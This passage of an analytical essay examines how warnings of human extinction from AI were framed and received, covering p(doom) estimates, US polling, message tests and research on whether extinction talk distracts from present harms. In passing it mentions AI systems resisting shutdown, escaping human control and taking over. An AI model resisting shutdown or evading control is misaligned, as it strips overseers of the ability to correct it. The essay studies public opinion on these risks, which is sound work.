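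A question about dystopia is much harder to write. Suppose a tournament asked whether humanity would be living under a permanent dictatorship in 2100. The judges could probably agree on whether a government was a dictatorship, but they could not observe whether it was permanent. The Soviet Union looked durable in 1980 and was gone by the end of 1991. If people lost influence to AI systems but lived comfortably, the outcome would be even harder to judge, because people could disagree about whether anything bad had happened and whether it could be undone.

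Forecasters can ask about democratic decline as a partial substitute for permanent authoritarian rule. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which classes countries by how democratic they are. The experts saw a roughly 25% chance that two more of the largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Anyone will be able to score that forecast by looking up the index in 2040. The score still wouldn't show whether the change was permanent, since a country could turn authoritarian in 2039 and hold free elections in 2050. Tournaments could get closer to measuring permanence by asking about longer periods, or about whether a country had lost every ordinary means of replacing its government.

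A careful forecaster therefore has a good reason to ask about extinction, which probably helped make it the outcome with the most numerical estimates. But a survey can be useful even if its answers are never scored against what happens. AI Impacts could have asked half its respondents about extinction and the other half about humanity surviving but being permanently disempowered. It would take decades to check either answer, but the same is true of the answer to the combined question.

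### Different disasters on one list

People who work on AI risk casually call all these numbers "p(doom)", meaning a person's probability of a disastrous outcome from AI. The term started as shorthand among people who already knew one another's views, and "doom" never had a fixed meaning. Some people use it for extinction and others for any ruined future. People also use different time limits, and only some assume that someone will build very powerful AI.

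Lists of p(doom) hide these differences. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a popular online list as giving the probabilities that experts assign to "human extinction from losing control" of superintelligence. But the list's notes show that Christiano's entry is his estimate of the chance of an irreversibly messed-up future, and that Holden Karnofsky's "10–90%" comes from a remark about AI takeover. Yoshua Bengio's 20% was for a future that "turns out catastrophic", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Geoffrey Hinton's own impression is above 50%, but he says 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of people who are less worried.

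The same mixture reached a mass audience in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic put these figures in the news. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, was unusually clear that he meant human extinction, and put the odds of it within the next decade above 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported his forecast in those terms. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* then wrote that influential people had "echoed" his position for years, citing, among others, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

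Amodei's position is different from Hubinger's. His earlier estimate of 10–25% was for something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could mean extinction, a world dictatorship or perhaps a terrible war from which people recovered. Someone who reads Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's figure as odds of extinction will think Amodei is more than twice as worried. But if extinction made up only a third of Amodei's 25%, his odds of extinction would be about 8%, below Hubinger's. He may also have had a longer period in mind than ten years.

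Axios explained that "doom" is a catch-all term, but it listed only causes, such as terrorists with biological weapons or machines that resist being shut down, and didn't say that people might survive some of them. Like Harris and Raskin three years earlier, it asked readers to imagine an aircraft, this time with Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe just before takeoff.

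Christiano was also in the news that week because he had just joined OpenAI's board. He still distinguished between losing control of AI and people dying as a result. He wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to "permanently lose control of it", and that most people "could die" if that happened. He also saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) quoted that last phrase just below the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, which presented it as support for a warning of extinction.

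## Did warnings of extinction move the public?

Most Americans agreed with the CAIS statement within days of its publication, and by September 2026 most told pollsters that AI might destroy humanity. Far fewer counted AI among the issues that mattered most to them. Some campaigners blame the word "extinction" for this, while others think they should use it more. The evidence is mainly opinion polls, mostly American, plus one test of competing messages and some psychology experiments.

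### Who agreed with the CAIS statement?

On 2 and 3 June 2023, three days after the statement came out, the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) showed it to 2,407 American adults. It recruited them through Prolific, a paid-survey website, and adjusted the results to match the population by age, education, party and other traits. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, but a majority of every age group supported it.

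Agreement was higher in July, when YouGov put the same claim to 1,001 voters and 70% agreed, according to the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. The institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned the poll and used the results to announce its launch, so it had an interest in a high number. But the two results may be closer than they look, because 69% of the people in the June poll who took a side agreed.

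But the June poll also found little increase in daily worry about AI. About 68% of adults worried "only a little bit" or not at all in their daily lives about its possible negative effects, compared with 71% in mid-April. Rethink Priorities calculated that a randomly chosen American in June would be more worried than one in April 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Between the two polls, Hinton had left Google and the CAIS statement had made headlines around the world. Daily worry is a demanding test, though, since few people who fear nuclear war think about it every day.

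The same respondents gave a percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 15% and the mean 26%, but the most common answer was around 1%, and about 13% of people put the chance at zero. In a poll on 14 April, the same pollsters had offered words instead of percentages, and 66% had called extinction from AI "not at all likely" (Rethink Priorities, 2023). That poll also asked about the next 10 and 50 years rather than the period to 2100. Since worry had hardly changed in the seven weeks between the polls, the new format probably explains most of the difference, because a person who would choose "not at all likely" may still answer 5% or 10% when asked for a number.

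### Why did some people disagree?

For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the think tank Rethink Priorities showed the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time 31.2% disagreed, apparently a little over 300 people. Researchers sorted their comments by theme, and some fitted more than one.

The most common objection, from 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, and many of these people mentioned climate change. Younger people said this more often than older people (43.3% against 27.8%). Another 23.4% didn't believe that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said that it wasn't a threat yet. One person remembered writing a school or college paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Another said that they couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Smaller groups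 trusted people to keep AI under control or pointed to its benefits.

Many of them rejected the statement because of its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which was the reason Schneier had signed it. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Their comments suggest that the comparison may have lost CAIS more agreement than the word "extinction" did. However, someone who thinks AI matters less than nuclear war might still want governments to regulate it.

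A few people rejected extinction but feared something else. One saw a far greater danger in governments turning the technology against their own citizens, and might have agreed with a sentence that mentioned dictatorship. Rethink Priorities didn't count how many others felt the same way, but its figures give a rough upper limit. If 23.4% of the 31.2% who disagreed did so because they doubted extinction, they made up about 7% of the whole sample. Even if a wider wording had won over all of them, agreement would have risen by only about seven points. The wording could have mattered more for how strongly people agreed, but neither poll can show that.

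### How can so many agree and so few care?

It is easy to agree with a statement in a poll, because the pollster raises the subject, supplies the wording and doesn't ask respondents to give anything up. To find out whether people care about an issue, pollsters have to ask them to weigh it against others, for example by asking which issues matter most to their vote. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute acknowledged this problem when it announced its 70% figure, writing that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

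The clearest evidence comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and still didn't put AI in their top two.

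Since 27% of voters expected extinction and 25% both expected it and left AI out of their top two issues, only about 2% expected it and ranked AI highly. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in seventeen of all voters. The percentages are rounded, so the difference could be somewhat larger or smaller, but people who thought AI would probably end the human race seem to have been barely more likely than others to call it a top issue.

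This doesn't necessarily mean they were indifferent. Two issues is a short list, and somebody who can't pay the rent may put the cost of living first whatever they think about the long run. Voters may also leave out problems that no candidate offers to solve. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI. A voter who fears extinction but sees no difference between the parties on it has little reason to base a vote on that fear.

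When YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to bring it about. More people said the same about nuclear weapons (70%), a world war (67%) and an act of God (62%). AI ranked above only a global inability to have children (36%) and an alien invasion (25%). Since a quarter of respondents thought aliens were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, an answer of "somewhat likely" in such a survey can't mean very much.

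### Do people think extinction is worse than other disasters?

"Extinction" may also mean less to the public than to the people who chose the word. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether ordinary people share the judgement behind Parfit's thought experiment, that killing everyone is far worse than killing almost everyone. Its 2,507 participants were members of the British and American public and British students.

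Most participants thought that humanity should try to prevent its own extinction. The researchers then asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. People who ranked them in that order also said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. Parfit would have chosen the last two, but only about a quarter of participants in the British sample did.

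The answers changed a great deal with the question. When the researchers reminded participants that humanity could still have a long future if some people survived and rebuilt, but would have none if everybody died, the share who found extinction uniquely bad roughly doubled. In another version, they asked participants to imagine that humanity would have a much better future, without war or crime, unless it went extinct, and the share rose to about three quarters. It also rose when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them.

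Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths, and that once they picture 80% of the world dying, the deaths of the other 20% don't seem to make a comparable difference. If that is right, most readers of the CAIS statement probably took "extinction" to mean an enormous number of deaths. They could still have found it terrifying, but they would not have been thinking about the loss of the future, which mattered most to Bostrom and Ord.

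In the experiment, a few sentences about the long-term future changed many people's judgement, which suggests that the wider idea of existential catastrophe isn't too difficult to explain to the public. The same sentences might make a permanent tyranny seem worse too, but Schubert and colleagues didn't test that. They also measured moral judgements only once, and a person can decide that extinction is uniquely bad and never think about it again.

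### Which messages did people say would make them act?

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested warnings of extinction against other warnings about AI to find out which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Several of the researchers worked for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to act on AI risk. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling.

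Respondents who are forced to choose can't call everything important. A message scores zero if people pick it as the best about as often as the worst. Jobs scored highest, with children close behind, and the three messages about children did similarly well despite their different wording. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Inequality, mental health and existential risk scored poorly, with existential risk last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

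The researchers offered three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more readily with things that resemble their own experience. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledged that they had borrowed these ideas from research on other subjects and had no direct evidence that the explanations apply to AI. They also pointed to Google searches for "AI extinction", which peaked in late May 2023, when the CAIS statement appeared. There were far more searches for "AI suicide" in August 2025, after news reports about the death of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine. Searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero until August 2025.

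The result is decent evidence that jobs are a better subject than extinction for a campaigner who has room for one short message and wants the average American to sign a petition. It is weaker evidence that warnings of extinction don't work. The test compared messages with each other, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had been powerful. The researchers did not include a group that saw no message or check whether anyone signed anything. They also acknowledged that they had tested only a few of the many possible wordings.

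The researchers also had a view to defend. They argue through much of their paper that campaigners should talk about concrete, familiar harms, and they present the test as confirming this. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but people who hoped for the opposite result might have written better messages about extinction. Even the winning theme, jobs, had a problem. People in focus groups cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as political. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

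The choice of themes matters more for the question of what the CAIS statement left out. The six themes didn't include dystopia or the loss of human control. Inequality comes nearest, but a very unequal society can still change its government. So the test compared extinction mostly with present and near-future harms, as the CAIS press release and newsletter had done in 2023. Campaigners can't learn from it whether a warning of permanent dictatorship would have ranked near the top with jobs or near the bottom with extinction.

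One of the paper's own examples suggests that warnings of dictatorship might have moved the public more than warnings of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion, although nuclear war could also kill nearly everyone. They say the danger didn't feel remote because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If familiarity matters that much, warnings of dictatorship have an advantage, because millions of people have lived under dictators.

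### The campaigners' reply

Some campaigners have tried the gentler approach and given it up. An organiser at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, once thought the group should recruit people whatever their reasons for joining. The organiser hoped they would later come to worry about extinction, as people who give up meat for the climate's sake often come to care about animals. After thinking about it for about a year, the organiser decided the plan was a mistake.

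The main problem was that hardly anyone joined. The organiser persuaded the people running a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The organiser now thinks extinction should be at the front of everything the group does. For instance, PauseAI used placards and speeches to present extinction as a major reason to care when it protested that Google DeepMind had broken safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul.

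The organiser's experience shows that a group known for one cause had trouble recruiting people who cared about another. People sometimes cite such experiences as evidence that those who join because of other worries never come to worry about extinction, but this one doesn't show that, because the artists never joined. It also doesn't directly contradict the message test, since copyright wasn't one of the six themes and the organiser didn't describe a comparable campaign about jobs or children.

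The two sides also want different things from the public. A protest group needs a small number of people who will give up their weekends, and those people may well respond to the most extreme danger. Trippenbach and colleagues want large numbers of voters to put pressure on politicians, and those voters needn't think about extinction. They argue that if teenage suicides led to a law making companies test chatbots before release, governments could later use the inspectors and legal powers it created against greater dangers. They concede that politicians might instead stop at age limits for chatbots. PauseAI's organiser similarly expected that even a successful campaign on other grounds would have pointed the movement in the wrong direction.

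### What changed in September 2026?

Until 2026, there was a good case that warnings of extinction didn't hold the public's attention. Then, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Axios reported that the post, which accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", had drawn over 110 million views. The post drew a much stronger reaction when Evan Hubinger publicly agreed and gave his odds of human extinction.

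Views on X count how often a post appeared on a screen, so fewer people read it than the count suggests. But the episode undermines the idea that people will always turn away from such a subject. In 2025, respondents judged a few short, unattributed messages. In 2026, two people who had helped to build the technology gave the warning in their own names, one of them after resigning, and the technology had become far more capable. A test of written messages can't measure the effect of the speaker or the moment, which may matter as much as the theme.

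Polls soon followed. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% called the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. On 30 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

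Comparing these figures with The Argument's 27% from June does not show that fear of extinction more than doubled over the summer, for the reasons in the table.

| When | Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 76% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo News and YouGov, in SmarterArticles | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
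| May–June 2026 | The Argument, in Jain | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Mid-September 2026 | Politico, in The Express Tribune | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Late September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The shares depend heavily on the wording. Around three quarters of respondents agree when asked what AI *could* do, as in 2023. Far fewer agree when asked what is *likely*. The share fell from 53% to 27% between October 2025 and June 2026, while general worry about AI was, if anything, rising, so the difference must come mostly from how pollsters asked and whom they asked. These five polls can't show a large change in September, but they don't rule one out.

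A better test is to compare answers to the same question before and after the headlines about extinction. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, which Quinnipiac described as little changed. This is only one comparison, and it concerns daily life rather than survival, but it gives no sign that three weeks of those headlines had turned people against AI in general.

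The public had already been turning against AI for other reasons. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes towards AI had cooled that year after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. In March, 70% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs. In June, the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported growing concern about AI and the jobs it might take. Axios noted that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. Any estimate of how far the warnings of extinction changed public opinion between 2023 and late 2026 has to allow for these other concerns.

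YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives it was 45% in 2023 and 44% in 2026. Since the comparison covers about three years, it can't show how much of the liberal increase, if any, came after Coxon's post.

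The gap between the parties is new. In a July 2023 poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats said AI could eventually threaten the human race. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that by 18–21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. These questions differ, but answers to YouGov's repeated question about the end of humanity show the same divergence. The most likely cause is politics rather than the wording of any warning, since President Trump had dismissed fears about existential risk and opposed slowing AI down. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk.

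Many people who heard the warnings also doubted the motives behind them. About half of the Politico respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful or important. The critics who called such warnings advertising in 2023 had evidently persuaded a large minority.

The public wanted fairly moderate action. Asked to choose, 48% of the Politico respondents would pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% would continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized its own poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Public support for slowing down came before Coxon. In July 2023, 72% of voters already preferred slowing AI down, and 8% wanted to speed it up.

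It is still unclear whether the events of September raised the priority that voters give to AI, which the earlier warnings seem to have affected least. The best test would be to repeat The Argument's question about voters' top two issues. The warnings may also have worked by influencing senators, who can act on a warning even if most voters have half forgotten it. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was calling senators together for a briefing on the technology's "extraordinary dangers".

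### The comparison nobody seems to have tested

To find out whether the warnings lost support by narrowing to extinction, researchers would need to assign people at random to read different warnings. One group would read that AI might kill everyone, another that it might make a dictatorship permanent, and a third that people might slowly lose all influence over their societies. A fourth group would read no warning. The researchers would then ask everyone how AI ranked against other issues and, ideally, count how many in each group signed a petition a month later. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with warnings of extinction, but they were testing whether such warnings distract people from present harms.

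Some surveys come a little closer. Clearer Thinking asked people to rate 16 concerns about AI and found that the suffering of AI systems worried them least, but ratings can't show which warning would change anyone's mind. In the Yahoo News poll of October 2025, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, ten points more than thought it would destroy humanity. The gap is consistent with some people imagining that humans could lose control of AI and survive.

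Polls from autumn 2026 suggest the same. In Quinnipiac's, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves, even though that month's news had mostly been about the second danger. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Ortutay and Sanders report that about as many said the same of protecting workers. In the message test, which made people choose, jobs had easily beaten existential risk. "Human control" might therefore be a much stronger message than extinction, or it might have scored well only because respondents could call everything important.

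A similar doubt applies to fears of an oppressive state. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 76% of Americans were concerned about its effect on government surveillance, and 41% about a technology ending the human race. A warning that AI could entrench a dictatorship would therefore reach many people who already worry about surveillance. But most of those 76% were probably thinking of existing surveillance, such as cameras and phone tracking, which a later government could still switch off.

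## Did talk of extinction draw attention away from other dangers?

On the day the CAIS statement came out, critics began to argue that talk of extinction would make people and governments care less about other dangers from AI. Researchers call this claim the *distraction hypothesis*. If it is true, the warnings did more harm than the polls suggest, because a warning that voters half ignore does little harm unless it distracts them from other dangers.

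Nearly all the evidence is about present harms. Talk of extinction could also have drawn attention away from permanent dictatorship or gradual disempowerment, but hardly anyone has tried to measure that.

### What the critics said

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan asked, "why focus on extinction in particular?" They thought that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and guessed that most signatories expected runaway AI to need a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. They wrote that if the signatories really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once.

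The three had concerns beyond present harms. They argued that the greatest risks from technology have come from people using it "to accumulate power and wealth", and that the company leaders who signed were best placed to do so. They also expected power-hungry governments to use AI against people's freedom. Schneier shared this fear, but neither he nor the three said that the loss of freedom would be permanent.

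In June 2023, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* objected that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings tech companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objected that company executives and technologists were dominating the conversation while other communities were left out.

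Alex Hanna and Emily Bender went further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threats, and accused corporate labs of steering regulators towards "imaginary scenarios". If the danger of extinction is imaginary, attention to it is wasted even when it takes none from other dangers. But they also compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", which has aged badly and gives readers less reason to trust their dismissal of extinction.

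Few critics explained how the distraction would work. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, was an exception. It pointed out that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. A law written with superintelligence in mind could even obstruct other laws. For example, limiting the open release of AI models might help to prevent a rogue AI but make it harder to keep AI transparent or prevent monopolies. The essay listed mass surveillance and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments among the neglected dangers.

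Some critics still argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from other dangers. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk thesis an "ideological distraction" from the extreme concentration of computing power.

### Why others doubted it

Hendrycks replied in 2023 that societies can manage several risks at once, so the answer was "yes/and" rather than "either/or". This shows that a person can consistently worry about both extinction and bias, but a busy minister may still attend to only one.

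The philosopher Huw Price answered *Nature*'s editorial within weeks, in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), and again in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). The second title is his slogan for a rule of risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Airlines have roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price thought that was a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might kill everyone. *Nature*'s editors would have needed to be almost certain that this wouldn't happen before dismissing the danger, and Price saw no sign that they had the expertise to be so sure.

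Richards and colleagues compared this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however small that chance is. They noted that people spend little on protection from asteroids, which could also wipe out the species. Price answered that the probabilities researchers give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The two sides therefore disagree more about how likely extinction is than about whether attention is scarce.

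Price's rule doesn't depend on anyone dying, so it would give as good a reason to watch an unlikely route to permanent dictatorship, if the dictatorship would be about as great a loss as extinction.

Neither reply shows whether attention to present harms fell. Late in 2023, a researcher in AI governance found that Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after that spring's publicity about extinction than before it. In a simple statistical model, more interest in existential risk was associated with fewer searches for copyright but more for Emily Bender, and most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant.

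The researcher admitted that each piece of evidence was weak. ChatGPT had made people more curious about all AI topics, so searches for "algorithmic bias" might have risen even faster without the talk of extinction. The check also covered only a few months, and none of the search terms concerned dictatorship or the slow loss of human influence.

### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Experiments can deal with the ChatGPT problem, because researchers decide what each participant reads. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

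One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a fourth saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in content but not in style.

In Study 1, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In Study 2, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant its impact would be. In Study 3, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

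The table shows how the existential headlines affected people's ratings. The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
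| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

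The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. Six of the seven estimates for those harms rose, though only one rise was clearly more than chance.

The exception, the drop in the impact rating in Study 2, is what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Someone who has just read that AI might end humanity could well think that biased hiring software matters less. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, and Study 3 found a small rise instead. Judging by Study 3's P-value, a true drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely, at least among Americans. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, so the headlines may have had a different effect in Britain. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered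 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so one stray result isn't surprising.

Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harms could include the end of humanity. Similarly, most people in the experiments on Parfit's question didn't see extinction as uniquely bad.

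The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people less concerned about bias or job losses, but they can't show the effect of years of such headlines. Ratings are also a weak test of whether one danger draws attention away from another, because people can rate every danger highly, while newspapers and parliaments have to choose which to address. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't test whether the headlines affected concern about locked-in dystopia, permanent stagnation or gradual disempowerment. Those dangers might be easier to neglect than present harms because people don't know anyone who has been harmed by them.

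### What the newspapers covered

Studies of news coverage could show whether extinction took space from other dangers. *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It covers 2,705 articles about AI that six Spanish news outlets published between December 2022 and November 2023, and sorts the passages that used the word "risk" by who or what was in danger. "Risks to civilisation and humanity" was the largest category, at 27.7%, just ahead of risks to individuals, at 26.5%.

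Mentions of risk peaked in April, May and November. If talk of extinction had drawn attention away from other dangers, newspapers should have mentioned those dangers less often in the months when they wrote most about the fate of humanity. The last column of the table, calculated from the researchers' counts, allows for the growing number of articles about AI.

| Period | Articles about AI | Mentions of risks to civilisation and humanity | Mentions of all other risks | Other risks per 100 articles |
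|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 234 | 25 | 55 | 24 |
| May 2023 | 316 | 31 | 38 | 12 |
| November 2023 | 411 | 42 | 58 | 14 |
| The other nine months | 1,744 | 54 | 245 | 14 |

These six outlets covered other risks a little less often than usual in May, about as often as usual in November and much more often in April. The numbers are so small that May's dip could easily be chance. In these outlets, talk of humanity's fate seems mostly to have added to the coverage of other risks rather than replaced it.

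García-Orosa and colleagues instead link the peak in May's figures to the CAIS statement, and conclude that the statement amplified extreme scenarios at that moment. But it came out on 30 May, so it could have affected only the last two days of the month. Hinton's departure from Google is a more likely cause of the peak.

Their study gives some support to *Nature*'s complaint about who was speaking. Businesses accounted for 21.5% of the voices in the debate, and charities and campaign groups for 3.8%. But journalists and governments together made up more than half.

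The categories make it impossible to track articles about outcomes that people would survive. "Civilisation and humanity" covers losing control of a superintelligence, but also disinformation campaigns and espionage. Mass surveillance comes under individuals, and the growing power of tech companies under the economy. An article about a dictatorship that nobody could remove might have gone under any of the three.

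Extinction looks much less prominent in a larger sample. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to classify the harms in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the articles, and societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, in 50.6%. The Spanish figure is higher partly because the Spanish team counted only passages containing the word "risk" and used a wider category. Still, existential risks appeared in too few articles to have greatly reduced coverage of other harms.

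The researchers also had a category for "structure and power", which might have captured fears about who ends up in charge, but they left it out of the results because the language model classified it so poorly. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a companion study of six countries by the same team, comes closer to measuring coverage of gradual disempowerment. One of its seven categories combines the loss of human agency with over-reliance on AI. This category was the least covered, at 9.3% of articles, and many of those articles must have been about everyday over-reliance, such as doctors accepting an AI system's output without checking it.

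Low coverage of permanent dictatorship and gradual loss doesn't prove that talk of extinction pushed them out, because newspapers may never have covered them much. To find out, someone would have to count articles on both subjects month by month, starting well before 2023, and none of these studies did. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) did compare coverage before and after ChatGPT. It found that the share of AI articles with some language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, but also that journalists more often mentioned "AI risks" without saying which ones.

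Academic writing has a similar gap. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few covered politics or the power of big technology companies. But they searched for phrases such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI", so they would have missed papers about AI and dictatorship that used none of these phrases.

### What governments discussed

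By the time the experiments were published, Narayanan had dropped the distraction argument. He wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He separated the effect on individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi had tested, from the effect on the coalitions of campaigners who influence policy. He didn't think the fear about coalitions had come true either, and said that people worried about safety and people worried about ethics had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were reluctant to cooperate.

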